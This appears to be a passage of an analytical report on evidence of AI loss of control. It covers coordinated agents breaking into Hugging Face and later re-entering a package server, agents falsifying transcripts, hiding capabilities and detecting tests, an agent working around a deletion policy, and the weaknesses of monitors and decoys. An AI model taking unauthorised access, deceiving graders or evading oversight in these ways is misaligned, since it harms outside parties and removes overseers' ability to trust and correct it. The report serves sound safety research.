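METR found that the agents depended on experiments that could make the agent running them fail its own task. In one kind, an agent deliberately crashed the program it was supposed to exploit, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If none did, the agent had almost certainly lost its chance to pass. An agent that cared only about its own score should not volunteer for this. Some volunteers had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their computing budget or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, which the agents called their "peers". Of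 the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. It thinks the habit of cooperating carried over to situations where the tool was switched off, which is plausible. The cooperation would then be a side effect of training rather than a plan, but it still matters for the seizure pathway, because agents that help one another without instructions could do so for worse purposes.

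The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed clear interest in doing so. In 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

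OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the logs and the transcripts are separate records. If they are the same, some of the falsification reached the evidence people would rely on after an incident.

METR's conclusions about motive have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimates that the model accounted for about 5% of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the agents in the attack would have done something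 worse in other circumstances.

### The Level 2 rating

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 on its six-level scale. Level 2 covers repeated research findings or isolated incidents in real use. The institute chose this level because the behaviour had spread from test environments to production systems, and because every case involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

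One could argue for a Level 3 rating, whose criteria include a consistent pattern, combined indicators and growing coordination. The institute found a consistent pattern and identified deception and manipulation as well as resource acquisition in the AISI case. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The rating came 20 days before METR described how hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

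The case for staying at Level 2 is that these incidents happened in tests, under conditions unlike ordinary use. The operators had disabled some safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial use, attempts to compromise its infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer in some comparisons. The scale leaves unclear how to classify a test that harms outsiders, probably because this was not an obvious case to plan for when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the scale in February.

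### Incidents in ordinary use

Most evidence from ordinary use of AI comes from people who post about it online. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, described deception or alarm, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and used AI models to filter them.

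| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first, lenient screening | 183,420 |
| Posts with clear evidence (at least 5 out of 9) | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. An incident counts if it shows disobedience or concealment, not necessarily both. In one, an AI agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated commands to stop. In another, Claude wrote a message giving itself permission to publish a website, then claimed the message came from the user. In the highest-scoring case, the maintainer of a widely used software project rejected code that an agent had offered, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him.

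Most of the evidence is modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that many of the more harmful cases, such as deleted databases, might have been plain mistakes. The model that did the scoring agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but the comparison used only 52 posts.

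Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. The increase in incidents therefore seems too large to be explained by growing public interest alone.

It could still have happened without the systems getting much worse. Three things determine the number of incidents that appear online:

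reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × chance that someone posts good evidence

Suppose that use of AI agents grew by a factor of 2.5 over the period, while the rate of misbehaviour and the chance that someone posted about an incident each grew by a factor of 1.4. Reported incidents would then have grown by a factor of 4.9, although the systems misbehaved only 40% more often for a given amount of use. A large increase in use is plausible, because several popular agents and more capable models came out during those months. The comparison with other posts helps to control for the chance of posting, but nobody outside the companies has the count of total use needed to tell from these figures whether the rate of misbehaviour rose, stayed the same or fell.

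X also gives a distorted sample. Its users include many programmers and people interested in AI, who would recognise strange behaviour and know how to document it. A hospital or a bank might forbid its staff to post anything. The true number of incidents is almost certainly much higher than 698, and the missing ones are likely to come from places where mistakes do more harm.

Users can post only about deception they notice, which is a more serious bias when looking for signs of AI seizing power. The count could fall because agents had become better at concealment, so a fall would be hard to interpret. A rise is still evidence of more visible misbehaviour.

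The Loss of Control Observatory, which monitors such incidents, has since counted 306 for July. If the method had not changed, that would be slightly fewer than in the last month of the original study. If the earlier growth had continued, there would have been more than 1,500. The most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, also happened in July, but the original method would probably have excluded it because it began in a test. Someone who followed only the monthly total would have seen nothing unusual.

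### How the incidents bear on the four views

The incidents show that at least some current AI systems reveal aims their operators do not share. Few people expect every such system to hide its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect weak systems to misbehave visibly and only sufficiently capable ones to wait. OpenAI's research model was among the more capable models of its time, but it was poor at strategy. Its agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, left tens of thousands of messages on a company server, and discussed their cheating openly in reasoning that OpenAI recorded. A system waiting for the right moment to seize power would need to understand its own situation far better.

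The incidents fit better with the view that failed attempts will come first. That view predicts clumsy misbehaviour that grows more competent, and there are signs of this. OpenAI reported in July that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. Hubinger's critic gave a 90% chance to a warning comparable to an ordinary crime, and a computer break-in that the victim reported to the police fits that description well. But the break-in was not a failed attempt to take over anything. It also would not pass Hubinger's own test for a warning shot, which requires a released model to cause obvious harm while trying to avoid detection, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

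An observer might have thought such an incident 80% likely by the end of 2026 if failures come first, and 50% likely if only the most capable systems stay silent. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6, and an incident would move the observer from 50:50 to about 62:38 in favour of early failures. These probabilities are invented, but the ratio should be fairly small because, under either view, current systems should get caught.

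Hubinger also argued that near copies with the same aims could act together, and the attack offers some support for this. Hundreds of agents running on two models divided up the work and passed on tools. On 19 July, agents from a third model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. But Hubinger thought coordination would make an attempt less likely to fail, and here it produced an enormous written record. How much that counts against his view depends on whether the agents would have written as much if they had been hiding from people.

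These agents took access that nobody had given them, so the delegation pathway is largely a separate matter. OpenAI's response is more relevant. Its staff could still take back control once they understood the problem. They stopped the tests, shut down the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, all on 20 July. They could not be as sure that they had finished, because OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model by 23 July, then found another one running on 29 July. On 27 June, staff had also been free to stop the agents but had seen no need to. No measure of technical control would have detected that failure of judgement.

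The events of early July closely fit Christiano's account, in which people repair small failures while the underlying cause remains. OpenAI fixed the server and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within about a day. The incident also shows how failures can be correlated, because agents that might each have given up on an impossible task joined a common effort once they found the message board. But OpenAI had given the agents very little authority, so the incident is not evidence of what they would do with a lot of it. The agents in Christiano's breakdown already run things that people depend on, and switching them off would do much more harm than cancelling a test.

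These incidents don't show whether a more capable system would be as easy to detect. Investigators could follow the attack because the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. The methods the agents developed for falsifying their records would work just as well on records that people read. METR found the 96 altered transcripts partly because the alterations were crude, and it could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

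## Whether a record without incidents is evidence of safety

A year without serious incidents could mean that AI had become safe, as many people would think, or that a system was hiding hostile aims until it could act on them. Investigators would have almost nothing to study from such a year, whereas the agent incidents of 2026 left them messages, logs and altered transcripts.

### What a quiet year rules out

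As an example with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks an AI system is 70% likely to be safe, 20% likely to be hiding hostile aims, and 10% likely to be hostile and careless. A safe system has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, since accidents can happen anyway. A system hiding hostile aims has the same chance, and a careless hostile one has a 20% chance. After a year without a serious incident, an auditor examines the system. Safe systems pass the audit 95% of the time, systems hiding hostile aims 60%, and careless hostile ones 30%.

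| The system is | Belief at the start | After a quiet year | After it also passes the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Hiding hostile aims | 20% | 22% | 15% |
| Hostile and careless | 10% | 2% | 1% |

After the quiet year, the observer is more confident that the system is safe, but only because the year nearly rules out a careless system. The observer also becomes slightly more confident that the system is hiding its aims. The odds of a safe system against a concealing one are 3.5 to 1 both before and after the year, and ten more quiet years would not change them.

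The audit does change those odds, because a concealing system is less likely to pass:

3.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 5.5

Failing the audit would be much stronger evidence than passing it. A concealing system is eight times as likely to fail as a safe one, so a failure would move the odds to more than 2 to 1 in favour of concealment.

A quiet record is informative only if hidden aims would probably have shown, so a long one can also help if hiding is hard to keep up. Suppose a concealing system has an 80% chance of a quiet year and a safe one has a 90% chance. One quiet year raises the odds of safety only from 3.5:1 to 3.9:1, but ten raise them to about 11:1. This assumes the concealing system is as likely to slip in the tenth year as in the first, which is doubtful if it keeps getting more capable.

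This result therefore depends heavily on the 60% figure. If a concealing system recognised the audit and behaved well throughout, its chance of passing might be 90%, and a pass would raise the odds only to 3.7 to 1.

### Can models tell when people are testing them?

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The usual score for this task is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

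*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer tests and a wider range of real conversations, using 746 transcripts. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody wanted a useful result or wanted to assess the model. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so their best scores can't be compared to establish a trend. But within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect tests too.

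A model that can correctly say whether it is being tested when asked may not consider the question unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models notice tests. Counting how often models raise the subject themselves gives a lower bound, since a model may notice a test and not mention it. In 2025 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

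More realistic tests can reduce how often models mention being tested without making them less able to recognise tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes results from AISI, which had worked on making its test environments more convincing. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another. But when AISI asked it to tell real sessions from artificial reproductions, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represented behaviour in real use.

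Models also mistake real use for a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models judged real coding sessions, and on average about half of their answers were "test". A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then behave well in much of its ordinary work. This is some comfort while models stay so suspicious, but the newest ones are getting better at telling tests from real use.

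### Does it change how they behave?

Recognising a test is not in itself a sign of hostile aims. It matters more whether the model then behaves differently.

One small experiment suggests that a recent model cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes putting Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment.

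Anthropic has also tried suppressing the patterns of internal activity linked to evaluation awareness. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. So the tests had made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was, though thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the effect was not yet large enough to spoil the results.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that found a gap in the other direction. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Statements by the models that they were being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real sessions.

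The models seem to have done badly because many misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. The test cases were matched to real ones only approximately.

This is some evidence against the view that today's models are already skilled at hiding hostile aims. A system that wanted people to trust it should have tried to do well in a safety test, and these models did worse than usual. But their behaviour did change with what they thought the test measured, so a model that guessed better would have looked safer, regardless of how it behaved in real use.

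### What internal readings have found

The newest models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to what they are doing, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges. Investigators therefore need evidence from inside models more than they used to, and Anthropic's 2026 system cards report the results of several attempts to get it.

Anthropic used a tool that gives a short, plain-language description of Opus 5's internal activity at each word or part of a word. An AI investigator then looked for places where the descriptions did not match what the model had written. In one case, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The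 final report did not mention the overlap.

In another case, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database that a business was using. The model worked around the policy and deleted them. Readings from just before the deletion suggested that it believed the user had approved this, but the transcript contained no approval. The tool also produced the phrase "self-preservation" when the model was writing notes for its own later sessions. Anthropic did not consider this concerning in itself, because the descriptions did not express a wish to survive.

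Anthropic says that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it knew the actions were transgressive. It is worrying when a model acts against its own understanding of the rules, but its aim in these cases was still the user's.

Readings of models' internals also show that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Later system cards use a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the readings connect this awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results.

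| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the 43% fits with the drop in Fable's cheating. But the percentage doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. An auditor would need both to know how far to discount a good result.

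None of these readings revealed a long-term hostile goal, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the tools would have found one. Anthropic mostly applied its tool for Opus 5 to transcripts that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, and a system that was hiding successfully would have produced few of those. The Opus 5 readings also came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released.

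### Searches for something planted

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an auditor finds a behaviour planted in a model. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Some behaviours were mild, such as flattering users, while others were closer to a hidden aim, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model and then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

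With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped less. On one of the easier groups of models they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on harder groups they often didn't help or made the agent worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to recognise useful evidence that a tool had turned up.

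These rates suggest that the invented audit, which caught 40% of concealing systems, was not absurdly pessimistic. The comparison is loose, because the auditor was a small model and a team of experts might do better. On the other hand, the auditor was allowed a generous ten guesses, and every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often the auditor would have flagged a model with nothing to find.

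*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could tell models that sandbag (hide how capable they are) from innocent ones. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

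The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model they cleared was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Their best method was to train a model on a single correct answer, which restored every sandbagger to full performance. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so it is easier to measure what a model can do than to tell whether it was hiding something.

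Five models and one team of auditors are far too few to give a reliable success rate, and a hidden ability differs from a hidden aim. Taylor and colleagues also point out that people had deliberately trained these models to fool auditors, which may make them harder to catch than a system that became deceptive by accident. A system that reasoned about its own strategy might be easier to catch, or it might adapt to the search. The game is still good evidence that a competent team can spend weeks of work on an audit and reach the wrong answer.

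### How much should failed searches reassure?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu objected that nobody should believe in a hidden plot without specific evidence. By late 2026, their view had more support than the absence of a catastrophe. People had searched many models for hidden long-range aims, using several methods, and had reported none that training had produced on its own.

The results for Opus 5 are a fair example. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no long-range strategic deception. The model tried to get around restrictions or reach services illegitimately in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and did so to finish the user's task. A check of 850 transcripts for sandbagging found 18 that looked at all odd. In 16 of those, the model had noticed a way to gain undeserved points and declined to use it. When AISI gave the model records of work in which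 an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, the model continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases (about 0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5.

If the methods were independent, results like these would add up quickly. Suppose a system passes five audits, each of which a safe system passes 95% of the time and a concealing one 60%. The odds that it is safe rather than concealing would rise from 3.5 to 1 to about 35 to 1, and concealment would be hard to take very seriously.

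But suppose half of all concealing systems can defeat every audit of this kind, and each audit catches the other half 80% of the time. A concealing system still has a 60% chance of passing any one audit, but its chance of passing all five is about 50% instead of 8%. The odds after five passes are about 5.4 to 1, no better than after one.

The real methods are probably somewhere in between. Most behavioural tests share the weakness of evaluation awareness, so each extra test adds less evidence than an independent one would. Readings of internal activity could fail for different reasons, which makes them more valuable than further behavioural tests. But Anthropic relies on Claude models to investigate and judge other Claude models. If Hubinger is right that related models may share the same hidden aims, the investigating model could have a reason to overlook those aims.

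If researchers search many models for long-range hostile aims and find none, that is a fair reason to doubt that current training methods usually produce such aims, but it is much weaker evidence about the next, more capable model.

An observer who began at odds of 3.5 to 1 could reasonably have moved to between 6 and 10 to 1 on the evidence of 2026. Reaching 35 to 1 would require better knowledge of how often the searches work. If investigators planted long-range aims in a model as capable as Opus 5 and the same search methods found them 95% of the time, a single clean result on a new model of similar ability would raise the odds from 3.5 to 1 to about 67 to 1. This assumes that aims that arise in training are as easy to find as planted ones.

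## Which monitoring could detect either pathway in time

Even a search that found hidden aims 95% of the time would be useless if the result arrived after the AI had taken control. A warning sign helps only if people still have time to act on it. Counting from the day the sign first appears, the condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until reversal becomes impossible

### Years for delegation, hours for seizure

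Suppose a statistical office measures AI's share of important decisions once a year and publishes the figure six months after the year ends. A jump in early January would become public about 18 months later. If lawmakers then took two years to pass a law and companies took another year to comply, the remedy would take effect about 54 months after the jump.

| Months needed | Detect | Decide | Act | Total |
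| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly figure, new law | 18 | 24 | 12 | 54 |
| Monthly figure published a month later, new law | 2 | 24 | 12 | 38 |
| Yearly figure, law already passed | 18 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Monthly figure, law already passed | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

A law that takes effect automatically when the figure crosses a set value saves 24 months, while publishing the figure monthly saves only 16. The law is harder to pass, because a legislature would have to agree to costly measures against a problem that had not yet appeared. The 54-month total applies only if lawmakers act on a single figure. If they wait for two more to confirm the trend, the total rises to 78 months.

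An intrusion happens too fast for any of this. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to gain extensive access at Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company on 19 July. Even an instant decision to stop the agents would have come six days after the break-in ended.

People can act quickly once they notice a problem. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions in July, but then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. This supports Verma's argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that AI companies moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss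 of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Her argument applies less well to delegation, because people can watch AI's role grow for years, and deciding and acting take up most of the 54 months.

Eurasia Review applies a similar condition to single operations: control has failed if accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an AI's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In its example, an officer suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent keeps redirecting the shipments through a separate service. So the time to act should include checking that the system has stopped. The test also works without knowing whether the system meant to disobey, which investigators may not find out for weeks.

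### Measuring who decides

Evaluators check whether a new model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but nobody routinely checks how people's decisions change when institutions start using it. In June 2026, RAND was developing agency audits to fill this gap. Moon and Boudreaux want such tests to measure whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the options people see.

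An audit before release could give a warning before any institution depended on the model, but the auditor would have to guess how people would use it. A week's trial with twenty officials would be weak evidence about an agency that had relied on the system for three years and stopped training replacements. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend tracking who makes up decisive coalitions over time.

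They leave this job to "organizations and governments" in general. Regulators seem best placed to do it because they can often demand records from the companies they supervise. An electricity regulator could sample important decisions every quarter and ask who chose the options, who could have decided without the AI, and whether anyone changed the result. The AI's developer couldn't do this alone because it sees a grid company's questions but not what the company does with the answers. The grid company couldn't either, because it can't see whether its neighbours have also let their engineers go.

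Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The wording of such a minimum matters. Suppose a committee of three people and two AI systems needs four votes to change anything. Any four members include at least two people, so the committee would satisfy a rule that every decisive coalition must include humans. But the two AI systems could vote together to block a change that all three people want. A better rule would require that people be able to decide without the AI systems' agreement.

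Neither rule would detect a committee whose human members approved everything without reading it, so the regulator would also need to test whether members catch planted errors. None of these measures would detect an AI that was secretly preparing to seize power without interfering in the committee's decisions.

### What value should trigger action?

Moon and Boudreaux do not give a value at which anyone should act, but the timing condition suggests how to choose one. If people's ability to manage without AI is falling at a steady rate, then

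trigger level = danger level + yearly fall × total delay in years

Suppose 90% of grid companies can run their networks without AI, and the share is falling by 10 percentage points a year. Suppose also that recovery becomes impossible below 40%, because too few engineers would remain to train the others. With a delay of 54 months, the trigger has to be 85%, which the share would reach after only six months, when it would be hard to tell a trend from a bad year. With a delay of 14 months, the trigger could be about 52%, which would leave almost four years to gather evidence.

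Nobody knows the danger level, and the fall may not be steady. If the rate of decline doubled to 20 points a year after an alarm at 85%, the share would reach 40% in 27 months, half the time the remedy needed. A regulator that expected the fall to speed up would have to set the trigger above 85% or, more practically, shorten the delay.

Another way to set a trigger is the one banks use for fraud. They expect some losses, compare them with the normal level, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, recommend doing the same for continuing harms from AI that never form a single incident. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They cite an analysis by Anthropic of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found that severe "disempowerment potential" occurred in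 fewer than one in 1,000 interactions but became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI uses different categories for related harms, so the companies would first have to agree on what to count.

Tolerances detect sudden changes better than slow ones. If AI's share of an agency's decisions rises by five points every year, it can go from 30% to 80% in a decade without any year looking abnormal. The agency would need a fixed limit on that share as well as an alarm for unusual jumps.

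### Watching the agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The guidance calls these agents "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It concerns systems that exist now, but many of its practices would also help against a system planning to seize power.

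The most basic tool is a continuous record of what each agent does, with a monitor that looks for actions outside the agent's task. The records should be hard to alter and should include actions the system blocked, because these show what an agent was trying to do. Before relying on the monitor, operators should have people and AI systems try to defeat it.

Someone still has to read the activity records. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* cites research by the security company BeyondTrust in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, roughly ten for every user request. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much to read that they relied partly on a model that had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, did not believe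 the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Activity records would also miss an AI that stayed within its permissions until it used them against people.

An inventory of an agent's access partly fills that gap by showing what the agent could do as well as what it has done. The operator lists every password, server and account the agent can use, then removes access to whatever its task does not require. The federal practices focus particularly on ways to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to run the model where nobody monitors it. BeyondTrust's analyst suggests measuring how long an organisation takes to identify every credential a given agent can use.

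The inventory has to come from searching the systems themselves, because a list of permissions that staff had granted would not have included the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in July. Even a thorough search would miss a copy of the model on a stranger's server. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help by tracking computing resources. It also warns that anyone can modify an openly released model with little oversight.

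### Outsiders inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can examine evidence that never reaches the public, such as training data and internal alerts. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

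- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason about doing so, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The last claim matters most to an observer worried about a hidden plan. If reasoning about such a plan would usually go unnoticed, finding none is weak evidence that no plan exists, and the other three claims offer little reassurance.

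The evaluators have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. This could be a serious omission, because evidence of misjudgements by staff is more likely to appear in their conversations than in a model's test results. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a misjudgement on 27 June, when they saw what its agents were doing and advised against stopping the test. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

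The companies also have some control over what the public learns. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators were less settled in October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture.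 A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

An evaluator who stays for months can investigate training and motives, but probably won't catch an attack that lasts two days. Evaluators also can't inspect companies that have not invited them.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and ten of them make a real attempt to escape its control. Its monitor catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Each day the monitor catches about ten attempts and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 1% of the alarms are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the company would need 32 people working eight hours a day to check them all.

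The problem grows as attempts become rarer. With one real attempt a year, the company would have to check about 365,000 false alarms to find it. Long before then, the staff would probably have come to expect every alarm to be false.

A second check on the flagged runs would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. If it confirmed 90% of the real attempts and only 1% of the false alarms, about nine real attempts and ten false alarms would remain each day. But if it used the same AI model as the first check, it might repeat many of the same errors and remove far fewer false alarms.

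Decoys offer a different trade-off. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal guidance suggests placing "canaries" where only an agent that has exceeded its access would find them. A canary might be a password that no task requires. Suppose only 20% of real attempts touch one, and a harmless run does so once in ten million. The company would then get about two real alarms a day and one false alarm every ten days. It would miss most attempts, but staff would have good reason to take each alarm seriously. However, a careful AI might learn to recognise the decoys.

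Coordinated attacks may be easier to find than attacks by a single AI, which would not set off a cluster of related alarms. If 700 agents join an attack and a poor monitor flags only 10% of them, it raises 70 alarms. Staff who looked at each alarm separately would lose those 70 among 1,000 false ones, but 70 alarms about the same server would stand out.

Monitors can also block a suspicious action first and investigate afterward. Deciding and acting then take almost no time, and a false alarm only delays one task. This works for a suspicious network connection but not for a suspicious trend in who makes decisions, because nobody can pause a country's welfare system for an hour while they investigate.

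### Most reporting duties begin with harm

By November 2025, Apollo Research had noted that California's SB 53 and the code of practice for the EU AI Act both refer to loss of control. But under the laws' definitions, an incident often becomes reportable only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found that all four categories of serious incident in the EU AI Act require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

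SB 53's rule on weights would not require anyone to report the grid company's AI merely for copying itself to outside servers, as it did in the second history. The law's only reporting trigger that does not depend on harm is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. This trigger is the closest match to the seizure pathway in either SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but it works only if the developer notices the deception. SB 53 then allows 15 days to report it, several times as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

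A better model comes from public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people die. Gomez and colleagues propose treating stolen weights, loss of developer control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction the same way. Such events leave little time to intervene, and a developer that detects the theft of its model's weights may never see the resulting harm.

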